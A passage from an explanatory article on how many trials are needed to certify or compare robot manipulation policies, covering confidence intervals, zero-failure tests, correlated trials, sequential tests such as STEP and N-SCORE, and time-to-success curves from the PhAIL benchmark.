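- A state commission fined the company $112,500, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). The local news site also reported a settlement with the injured woman of between $8 million and $12 million.

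The accident alone doesn't explain all of this. Both federal penalties were for leaving the dragging out of reports to the regulator. The California DMV also objected that Cruise hadn't disclosed the movement at a meeting the day after the accident. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the taxi business (GM, 2024), citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, not the accident. It had spent nearly $10 billion on the business since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*.

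The settlement is easy to include in an expected-cost calculation. Spread over 10 million to 100 million miles, it comes to between 8 cents and $1.20 a mile. The suspension is harder to include because it also stopped cars that had not failed, which kept the company from driving the miles it needed to average out the loss.

### When the average is the right measure

In many robot jobs, no single failure can cost much. Policy A's failures cost $0.10 each, so 1,000 trials will usually produce between $2 and $4 in failure costs. The average describes such a policy well, and its owner can concentrate on output. If a robot keeps trying until it succeeds, its average time per completed task is the time per attempt divided by the success rate. A robot that takes 20 seconds per attempt and succeeds 97% of the time needs 20.6 seconds per task. One that takes 25 seconds and succeeds 99.5% of the time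 needs 25.1 seconds, so the less reliable robot completes more tasks in the same time.

This works only if a retry has a reasonable chance of success. In Telrandhe and Sharma's sessions, the arm succeeded in 8 of 13 attempts to place the cube right after a failed placement, compared with 28 of 47 overall. Thirteen retries are too few to rule out a moderate difference between these rates, and in an earlier session the arm failed twice in a row from the same position, hovering 1 to 2 cm above the cube each time. Asking for help after two failures in a row saved no robot time. Of the 19 failed placements, 11 took less time than a typical successful one.

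*HyperSim* (2026) reports the success rate at the first attempt separately from the rate within three attempts, which keeps retries visible. *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule* (2026) instead counts each failure as twice the average duration of a success. At a success rate of 90%, the average time per trial is then 1.10 times the duration of a success, close to the 1.11 for a robot that retries until it succeeds. Converting failures into time is reasonable when a failure only wastes time, but it would penalize a broken part no more than a missed grasp.

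*RoboEval* (2025) found that the success rate distinguished between policies more strongly than the other measures it compared, but it still recommends using several measures.

Owners can design robot systems so that failures do less harm, as in warehouse picking. Rivière and Denain interviewed roboticists who put the reliability of deployed systems above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan arm, one of their examples, calls a person for help in the rare cases when it can't handle an item. It also works in an area without people, so a dropped item can't land on anyone's foot.

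## How many trials does it take to certify a reliability level?

Checking a claim of 99.9% reliability takes ten times as many trials as checking a claim of 99%. Testers can only show that a policy below a chosen reliability level would have been very unlikely to do as well as the one they tested. They can't prove an exact success rate with any number of trials, because a mediocre policy sometimes gets lucky.

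### What a count proves

Suppose a policy succeeds in 9 of 10 trials. Its true success rate could be 90%, but a policy with a true rate of 60% would also succeed at least 9 times in nearly 5% of such 10-trial tests. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that misses the true rate in at most about 5% of tests.

The simplest 95% confidence interval is the observed rate $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It fails when $\hat p$ is near 100%. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. For this reason, *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a procedure for testing policies whose developers keep the inner workings secret, rejects the method for certification. Three other methods work better.

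The Wilson interval contains every true rate $p$ that lies within $z = 1.96$ typical errors of the observed rate, with the typical error calculated from $p$ instead of $\hat p$. Its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the true success rate at which a policy would get at least as many successes as observed only 2.5% of the time. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower limit is the solution to $p^{20} = 0.025$, which is 83.2%.

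A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believed about $p$ before the test. If the tester considered every rate equally likely, then after $k$ successes in $n$ trials the updated distribution is $\text{Beta}(k+1,\, n-k+1)$. Wu and colleagues plot this distribution for their robot results. A tester who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the interval, which the other two methods don't allow.

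| 95% interval, two-sided | 9 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 59.6% to 98.2% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 55.5% to 99.7% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 58.7% to 97.7% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The choice of method matters much less than the number of trials, because it changes the limits by only a few percentage points. Clopper–Pearson suits certification best because it is the most cautious of the three and its error rate never exceeds the stated 5%.

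These intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Certifying a policy requires only the lower limit, so the whole 5% can go there. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the equation becomes $p^{20} = 0.05$, and the lower bound rises to 86.1%. Certification tests normally use this one-sided bound.

A narrow confidence interval requires far more trials than most papers report. For a policy that succeeds about half the time, a margin of 5 points requires about 380 trials. Abuelsamen recommends about 100 real trials for each reported rate, which gives a margin of 10 points. Toyota's 50 trials per condition give a margin of about 13 points. Abuelsamen also notes that the 2024 protocol from Kress-Gazit and colleagues sets no minimum number of trials.

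### The zero-failure test

To certify a reliability level $R$, the simplest plan is to run $n$ trials and issue the certificate only if all of them succeed. A policy whose true success rate is exactly $R$ passes with probability $R^n$, and a worse policy passes less often. If $R^n \le 0.05$, a policy that falls short of the level therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing. Solving for $n$ gives

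$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R}.$$

For $R = 0.99$, this is $-2.996 / -0.01005 = 298.1$, so the test needs 299 trials. Testers can also allow a failure or two, at the price of a longer test:

| Reliability level (95% confidence) | Trials, no failures | Trials, up to one failure | Trials, up to two failures | Robot time with no failures, at one minute per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 1 hour |
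| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 5 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 50 hours |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 | 499 hours |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes about ten times as many trials. The times exclude resets and scoring. If these add a minute per trial, certifying 99.99% reliability with one robot would take about 125 eight-hour days.

The rule of three is a shortcut for estimating $n$. When $R$ is close to 1, $-\ln R$ is nearly equal to the failure rate $1-R$, and $-\ln 0.05$ is nearly 3, so $n$ is about $3/(1-R)$. Conversely, after $n$ trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence.

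Testers can apply the same test to one kind of failure at a time. Policy B in the part-loading example broke a part once in 4,000 trials. To show that a policy breaks parts less often than that, testers need about 12,000 trials without a breakage, no matter how many other kinds of failure occur.

The failures also have to be counted correctly. If a judge recognises only 59% of failures, as the hypothetical vision-language model considered earlier does, 299 recorded successes rule out only failure rates above 1.7%, rather than those above 1%.

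Testers should also fix the allowed number of failures before they start. Suppose a team plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 473 trials because the table allows one failure in that many. A policy that is exactly 99% reliable now passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the team would also extend the test to 628 trials after a second failure, the policy passes about 9% of the time.

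A reliability level means little without its confidence level. GS and colleagues use 90% confidence as an example. At that level, 45 failure-free trials are enough to certify 95% reliability, compared with 59 at 95% confidence. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components. At 50% confidence, 69 failure-free trials would certify 99% reliability, and a policy with exactly 99% reliability would pass about half the time.

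### Good policies often fail the test

The zero-failure test protects the buyer, but it often rejects a developer's policy that is reliable enough. A 99.5% reliable policy fails half as often as a 99% certificate allows, yet it has only a 22% chance ($0.995^{299}$) of completing 299 trials without a failure. A 99.9% reliable policy has a 74% chance. To have a 90% chance of passing, a policy must fail no more than about once in 2,800 trials, or 1/28 of the failure rate the certificate allows.

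Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a policy's success rate is below 99%. A policy that fails once in 299 trials has an observed success rate of 99.7%, but that isn't enough evidence to certify it at 99%.

A longer test is better at separating good policies from bad ones. With about 1,940 trials and up to 12 failures allowed, the 99.5% policy passes 82% of the time, while a 99% policy still passes only 5% of the time. At one minute per trial, this takes 32 hours of robot time instead of 5. A developer who expects to pass comfortably can save time with the short test, but one whose policy is only somewhat better than the required level should use the long one.

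### Failures per hour and per mile

For a robot that works continuously, testers can replace trials with hours or miles. At a steady failure rate $\lambda$, the rule of three becomes $T \approx 3/\lambda$, where $T$ is the time or distance without a failure. To certify a mean time between failures of 1,000 hours, testers need about 3,000 hours without a failure. They could run ten identical robots for 300 hours each, but that would miss failures that appear only after long use.

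Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for driverless cars in a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, along with 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. The report gives the distance a driverless car would need to cover for three different purposes:

| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
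|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating a failure rate takes more trials than showing that it is below a limit. The relative margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$, where $x$ is the number of failures observed, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 failures. For a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time, testers would need about 96,000 trials to see that many failures, which is 32 times as many trials as the zero-failure test requires at that level.

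The figures for a 20% improvement assume a statistical power of 80%, so a car with a death rate 20% below the human rate would pass four times out of five. At 50% power, 5 billion miles would be enough. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. All these distances are best cases, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as exactly known, although it changes over the years and many injuries and crashes go unreported.

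They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before they put cars on sale. Waymo's fleet had driven almost that distance in service by June 2026. At its current pace, it would need about 40 more years to reach 8.8 billion miles, but it has already gone well past the distances required for injuries and crashes.

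### When no test can be long enough

Engineers faced this problem earlier with life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

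Developers sometimes hope to do better by recording how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs and projecting the trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions. According to the fitted trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

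Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian mathematics. If an observer knows nothing about a program beforehand and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for at least another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving a million. To have even odds that it will survive a billion hours, the observer must first watch it run for a billion hours without failure. Prior belief can make up for a shorter test only if it supplies nearly all the confidence. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds that the program will survive a million must already believe, before testing, that it is about that reliable.

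Most reliability claims about robot manipulation policies are well within reach of testing. An arm that makes one attempt a minute at 99.99% reliability fails about 0.006 times an hour, and Butler and Finelli class any rate above 0.001 failures an hour as "low reliability". The argument that testing is infeasible applies to failures that could kill or maim. To show that these happen less than once in 10 million hours, a company would need 30 million hours without one, which is nearly three and a half years of non-stop work for 1,000 robots. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but acknowledges this difficulty.

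### Can earlier evidence reduce the number?

Testers usually know something about a robot before the first trial. Engineers may have tested it in simulation, or given it a simple emergency stop that they can check thoroughly. A Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge in the prior, but a prior chosen for convenience can also add information that nobody has. For example, the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior are both meant to express near-ignorance, but a 99% claim requires 298 failure-free trials under the first and only about 190 under the second.

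Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the prior. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gave an early formal treatment of reasoning from an expert's uncertain claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to driverless cars. In the 2020 paper, the assessor states two beliefs before the road test: a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate meets an engineering goal $\epsilon$, and the lowest plausible failure rate. Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

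If no failures occur, the most pessimistic prior puts probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\epsilon$ and the rest just above the claimed limit $p$. After $n$ failure-free miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than $p$ is then

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Zhao and colleagues took the human death rate as the limit and a rate 100 times lower as the goal. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure was 275 million.

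The formula works for a robot arm as well. Suppose the claim is 99.9% reliability, which takes 2,995 trials without a prior, and the engineering goal was 99.99%:

| Prior confidence that the policy meets the 99.99% goal | Failure-free trials needed to claim 99.9% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The prior saves trials in this case only if the assessor is more than about 56% sure that the policy is ten times better than the claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting evidence for that confidence from simulation, the record of similar systems and safety subsystems simple enough to verify. Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical about track records. They calculate that if a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. A developer would therefore need eight earlier policies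 that all met the 99.99% goal to justify 90% confidence in the ninth. Each of the eight would need either about 30,000 trials or long service to show that it met the goal. The ninth policy would also have to resemble the others in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers have no accepted measure of similarity between software products.

The method also has two limits. First, however long the test, it cannot support a claim of a failure rate below the engineering goal, because the assessor expressed no belief about lower rates. Second, a single failure can make it require more trials than the ordinary test. If the assessor's floor is one failure in a million trials, then even with 90% prior confidence, claiming 99.9% reliability after one failure takes about 7,700 trials, compared with 4,742 in the ordinary test. This is because, after a failure, the pessimistic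 prior puts most of its weight on the possibility that the policy almost never fails, and the failure is strong evidence against that possibility.

### Trials that share a robot, a scene or an operator

All these calculations assume independent trials. Gao and colleagues note that robot trials may be correlated because of shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation. Correlation can greatly distort the result of a zero-failure test. Suppose one in five robots in a large fleet has a slightly misaligned camera and fails 5% of the time, while the others never fail. The fleet's failure rate is 1%, so a test for 99% reliability should pass it only 5% of the time. If every trial uses the same randomly chosen robot, the fleet will pass about 80% of the time.

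| How the team spreads 300 trials | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|
| One trial on each of 300 robots | 5% |
| 30 trials on each of 10 robots | 18% |
| 300 trials on one robot | 80% |

A team that tests one robot has an 80% chance of picking a good one, and further trials on it reveal nothing about the rest. Statisticians describe the loss with an effective number of trials,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

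where $m$ is the number of trials per robot and $\rho$ is the correlation between two trials on the same robot. Here $\rho$ is only about 0.04, but 300 trials on one robot are worth about as much as 23 independent ones.

The same policy can have very different success rates on real robots of the same model. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained shared policies on pooled attempts from up to 96 two-armed robots, then tested each policy 60 times on each of two robots that had contributed no training data. In one task, the robot had to plug in a charger, disconnect the cable from a phone and put the phone in its place. One of the earlier policies succeeded in 43 of 60 trials on one robot and 28 of 60 on the other.

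If the two robots were equally good, a gap this large would arise about 0.5% of the time. But it is the most lopsided of 54 such pairs in the study's main results, and among 54 pairs, at least one gap this unlikely would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The fleet's training records also suggest that some robots do better than others. In the 96-robot run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their episodes, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs. These records aren't a controlled test either, because the policy was changing during the run and the scenes and operators may have differed. The finished packaging policy succeeded in 59 of 60 trials on each test robot, so any difference had become too small to see.

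The study's confidence intervals assume that each policy's 120 trials are independent. Two robots are too few to check that assumption or to estimate how much results vary across a whole fleet.

Success rates also differ between human operators. As a human benchmark, six people packed phones by remote control, 20 times each. One succeeded 5 times, and two others succeeded 19 times each. A benchmark with only one of these people could have put the human success rate at 25% or 95%, when the average for all six was 75%.

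The best remedy is to spread the trials over as many robots, scenes and operators as possible. When trials follow each other without a reset, failures may also cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this case by adding a second unknown, the probability that an attempt fails if the one before it failed. The assessor must then state how likely it is that failures cluster.

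### Stopping when the results look good

A team can also invalidate the calculation by choosing when to stop. Suppose it blames each failure on a loose cable or an odd starting position, restarts the count, and certifies 99% reliability after 299 successes in a row. A policy that is exactly 99% reliable will eventually produce such a run, after about 1,900 trials on average (32 hours at one minute each), so the certificate shows only that the team kept testing long enough to get one.

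The team should fix the number of trials in advance and report every trial it starts, along with its reasons for excluding any. Sequential tests let testers check the results as they come in and still keep the error rate below 5%.

### A new place or a retrained policy

A certificate covers only the operating distribution that the trials sampled. Suppose a policy is 99% reliable in one warehouse, and a second warehouse is identical except that 5% of the items come in a new kind of bag that the policy always drops. Its success rate there is 94%. The loss of reliability can be much larger, as it was for Toyota's shirt-folding policy after the laboratory was reorganised.

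GS and colleagues certify a policy separately at many combinations of sensor noise and actuator noise. The combinations that pass form the policy's "operational design domain", the range of conditions in which the certificate holds. Each combination needs its own trials, so a grid of 25 combinations with 45 failure-free trials each takes 1,125 trials. Running that many takes little time in simulation but a lot on a real arm. The grid also covers only the kinds of change that somebody thought to include.

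A company can reuse its old trials in a new place, but how much they help depends on how confident the assessor is that the new place is no more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support the claim that it was as safe as a human driver there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further test. With 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million miles in the second city. With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the distance it needed in the first city. The second city can require more miles than the first because the assessor started with a strong belief that the car met its engineering goal in the first city, but believes only that the second is probably no more dangerous.

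According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), companies tend to reuse old evidence completely or not at all. The paper proposes giving it partial weight. Companies can also deploy in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with little exposure to risk and expands as it accumulates failure-free operation.

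Retraining raises the same difficulty, because it produces a new policy. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a test supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small repair to ordinary software can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, so confidence has to come from a new period without failures. In a neural network, further training can change behaviour on every task. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the phone-charging policy succeeded in 60% of trials before the last stage of training. Training on the experience of 16 robots raised this to 97.5%, but the same method with two robots lowered it to 40%.

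Frequent retraining also gives a team many chances to pass by luck. If it runs the 59-trial test on ten versions, each exactly 95% reliable, there is a 39% chance that at least one will pass. The team can avoid this by choosing a version first and then certifying it with new trials. A team that retrains every week and wants to certify 99.99% reliability each time would have to keep three robots running day and night, with no time for resets.

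## How many trials does it take to show that one policy is better than another?

Developers often only want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one, without certifying a reliability level. This takes more trials than measuring a single policy, because chance affects both results. Suppose the old policy's true success rate is 60% and the new one's is 70%. If each runs 20 times, the old policy will score higher about 20% of the time, and the two will tie about 11% of the time.

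### False positives, false negatives and power

Testers usually accept a 5% chance of a false positive, which is a finding that one policy is better when it isn't. They call this chance the significance level, or $\alpha$. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Testers usually aim for 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of missing that difference (a false negative). A stricter significance level lowers the power unless testers also run more trials.

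To tell 60% from 70% with these settings takes 356 trials per policy, according to the standard formula:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.84 to 80% power. The numerator is 3.56 and the denominator is 0.01, so each policy needs about 356 trials. At one minute per trial, the comparison takes nearly 12 hours of robot time. This estimate assumes that trials are independent and covers only two policies.

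| True success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |
| 90% and 95% | 435 |
| 99% and 99.5% | about 4,700 |
| 99.9% and 99.95% | about 47,000 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many trials. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024), a paper about online experiments, gives a rule of thumb for the number needed, which is 16 times the variance of a single result divided by the square of the difference. For success rates of 60% and 70%, this gives 364 trials.

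In the last three rows, the better policy fails half as often as the other. Showing such an improvement takes about ten times as many trials with each additional nine in the success rate. It takes about 4,700 trials of each policy to show that the failure rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, whereas 299 trials without a failure are enough to certify a success rate of at least 99%.

Few published comparisons come close to this many trials. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on VLAs and similar policies, including those that introduced RT-2, OpenVLA and π0. The evaluations typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none of the papers reported a confidence interval or a paired statistical test. With 20 trials per policy, a test has 80% power only if the success rates differ by about 35 points or more, such as 60% against 95%. Kress-Gazit and colleagues observed rates of 83% and 65% in their pancake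 test, which used 17 or 18 trials per policy. Detecting a gap of that size with the same power would take about 86 trials per policy.

Testers can reduce the number of trials needed by running both policies from each starting arrangement and comparing only the pairs in which one succeeded and the other failed. If the policies disagree in 10% of pairs, detecting a 5-point difference in success rate takes about 310 pairs. If they disagree in 25%, it takes about 780. These numbers come from a formula in Arkhangelskiy's paper, although the paper states the results as 600 and 1,500, perhaps because it counts both runs in each pair.

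### Many comparisons

A benchmark of seven policies has 21 pairs to compare. If all seven were equally good and the testers checked every pair at 5% significance, they would make about one false finding on average. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Testing each of the 21 pairs at 0.24% keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one then takes about 680 trials per policy instead of 356.

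The same problem arises when a developer compares policies on many tasks and reports only the tasks where a difference appeared, so readers can't correct for the comparisons they don't know about.

### Why repeated checking inflates errors

Checking an ordinary significance test repeatedly and stopping as soon as one policy appears better increases the risk of a false positive. If two policies are equally good and a team runs a 5% test at five evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant result, it will report a false difference about 14% of the time. With 20 checks, the figure is about 25%. The observed gap between the policies varies by chance, and each check is another opportunity for it to be large enough to count as significant.

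In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in simulation by repeatedly applying Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates. They then developed STEP, a sequential test that lets the team check the results after every trial.

In STEP, the team first chooses a significance level and a maximum number of trials, such as 5% and 500 per policy. The method spreads the 5% evenly, so the allowed risk of a false positive grows by 0.01 percentage points with each pair of trials, one per policy. The decision to stop depends only on how many pairs the team has run and how often each policy has succeeded. Before the test, a computer works out whether to stop for every combination of these three numbers. It selects as many stopping combinations as possible while keeping the accumulated risk within the allowed limit, whatever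 success rate two equal policies share.

STEP can end a comparison early when two policies differ greatly. Two versions of a towel-folding policy, one trained eight times as long as the other, had success rates of 56% and 92% over 50 trials each. STEP would have detected the difference after 19 to 23 trials of each. This number changed only slightly when the maximum number of trials was 50, 200 or 500, so a team can set a generous limit without needing many more trials.

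In a harder comparison, two VLAs each made 100 attempts to put a carrot on a plate. Octo succeeded in 68% and OpenVLA in 76%. STEP's result was inconclusive, and Snyder and colleagues calculate that if these were the true rates, the team would have to allow about 500 trials per policy to reach a decision. Small differences are still hard to detect with sequential testing, and an inconclusive result doesn't show that the policies are equally good.

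Across three simulated tasks combined, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. Most of the saving came from one task, on which the policies succeeded 0% and 3% of the time. STEP needed 225 trials per policy on that task, while the other methods needed 329 and 417. On another task, one of the older methods needed slightly fewer trials than STEP. Comparing success rates near 0% still matters for reliability, because telling 97% from 100% is the same problem with successes and failures swapped.

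### A running product of evidence

STEP works only if every trial is a success or a failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a test called N-SCORE that accepts any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of subgoals completed. It keeps a running product $X$, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the product changes according to

$$X_{\text{new}} = \big(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\big)\,X_{\text{old}},$$

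where $r_1$ is the new policy's score, $r_0$ is the old policy's score and $\xi$ is a multiplier between 0 and 1. If $X$ reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at 5% significance, the team stops and concludes that the new policy has a higher average score.

The multiplier for each pair can depend only on earlier results, so it is 0 for the first pair. The hypothetical run below uses 0.5 for every later pair, whereas N-SCORE would adjust the multiplier each time.

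| Pair | New policy | Old policy | Factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.41 |

If the new policy then scored 0.5 higher in every pair, the product would pass 20 at pair 17.

The rule can be understood as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes part of it on the new policy before each pair. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. This limit holds across all the checks combined, so the team may check after each pair and stop whenever it likes.

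A large stake makes the product grow faster during a winning run but shrink more when the results reverse. Pairs 2 and 4 cancel out in the scores, but together they reduce the product from 1 to 0.94. Snyder and colleagues therefore choose the stake that would make the product grow fastest if future results resembled those so far. A poor choice delays the decision but can't raise the false-positive rate.

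### How large are the savings?

Snyder and colleagues tried the methods on existing results from the Toyota study, in which broadly trained policies were compared with single-task ones. They used five simulated tasks, with 200 trials per policy, and five real tasks, with 50 trials per policy. If a method reached no decision on a task, they counted all the trials. WSR is an older sequential method that also accepts graded scores.

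| Method | Trials needed in simulation | Trials needed on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size test | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, graded scores | 598 | 286 |
| WSR, graded scores | 604 | 260 |

In simulation, N-SCORE with graded scores used 70% fewer trials than the fixed-size test and 53% fewer than STEP. The paper's headline savings of up to 70% and up to 50% come from these results. On real robots, where trials cost the most, the savings were 43% over the fixed-size test and 24% over STEP.

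WSR did about as well as N-SCORE, so most of the gain came from stopping early and using graded scores. N-SCORE's advantage over WSR appeared in artificial data, where it needed 207 pairs on average and WSR needed 247. When trials are scored only as successes or failures, STEP is the better choice.

The number of trials that sequential testing saves also depends on the size of the fixed test it is compared with. Four of the simulated comparisons took 10 to 38 pairs to decide, so 200 trials per policy were far more than they needed. A team that had correctly guessed the differences between policies could have planned a much smaller fixed test, but sequential testing is useful mainly because teams usually can't guess them.

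With a Bonferroni correction, N-SCORE also ranked four RoboArena policies in 1,420 trials instead of about 2,560. It needed only 18 trials of the worst policy to show that it was inferior. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) improves on that correction. Once its method has decided one comparison, it passes that comparison's share of the allowed error to the undecided ones, which also determine the policy it runs next. On the four-policy RoboArena data, it needed about half as many trials as Bonferroni. In artificial tests that allowed up to 5,000 trials per policy, it needed 8% fewer trials with five policies and 37% fewer with ten.

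After 5,106 trials across all seven RoboArena policies, the top five were still statistically indistinguishable at 90% confidence. The benchmark's leaderboard method, a version of the Bradley–Terry model, still ranked every policy, but the policies it placed second and third swapped places between 2,450 and 5,106 trials. Badithela and colleagues count a ranking as wrong if it disagrees with average progress scores. This criterion may overstate Bradley–Terry's errors, because evaluators may prefer a policy for reasons that progress scores don't measure.

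All these sequential methods assume independent pairs of trials, so they don't directly apply to a robot that works without resets. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of factory jobs, points out that treating the jobs in a run without resets as independent would understate the uncertainty. Treating each whole run as one trial is safer, but an hour of work may then yield only one result.

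### PhAIL's time-to-success curves

Arkhangelskiy also argues that a success rate discards useful information, but proposes recording time instead of subgoals. For each item in the PhAIL benchmark, let $T$ be the time from the previous successful placement to this one. The time-to-success curve is

$$F(t) = P(T \le t),$$

the share of items that the policy has placed within $t$ seconds. A fast policy's curve rises early. A hard failure, such as an item lost off the table, counts as $T = \infty$, so the curve levels off below 100%, and the remaining gap is the hard-failure rate.

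For items still in progress when time runs out, Arkhangelskiy uses the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics. Suppose a robot attempts ten items. It places five within 20 seconds, and time runs out on two others at 20 seconds. Of the remaining three, it places one at 40 seconds and loses two. Counting the interrupted items as failures would put $F(40)$ at 60%. Kaplan–Meier assumes that the interrupted items would have succeeded at the same rate as the other three, which gives $50\% + 50\% \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 67\%$. This estimate is too high if the arm was permanently stuck on the interrupted items.

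The four policies were Physical Intelligence's π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, the small policy ACT and Hugging Face's SmolVLA. Each ran about 35 times with each of four objects: wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. SmolVLA had slightly fewer runs. For comparison, people steered the same robot by remote control for 396 episodes.

| Policy | Average time per item | Speed relative to people | Chance of beating a person on an item | Items lost outside the workspace |
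|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.7 s | **13.8%** | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | **77.2 s** | 13.3% | 9.5% | **3.5%** |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | **13.4%** | 5.7% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 2.7% | 4.9% |

Anything beyond 240 seconds, including a hard failure, counts as 240 seconds in the average time. People averaged 10.5 seconds, so even the best policies were about seven times slower. The relative speed is the human time divided by the policy's time, calculated for each object and then averaged. The next column compares a randomly chosen item from the policy with one from the human reference.

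These are all sensible summaries of the same data, but they rank three different policies first. The switch between π0.5 and GR00T means little, because the two are too close to tell apart. ACT's lead in the third column reflects a real difference in timing. Its curve crosses the others because it places more items very quickly but falls behind later. People are so much faster than the policies that only a policy's quickest placements can beat them, so this measure depends mostly on early successes. When Arkhangelskiy compared ACT directly with π0.5 and GR00T, ACT had about a 50% chance of being faster on an item.

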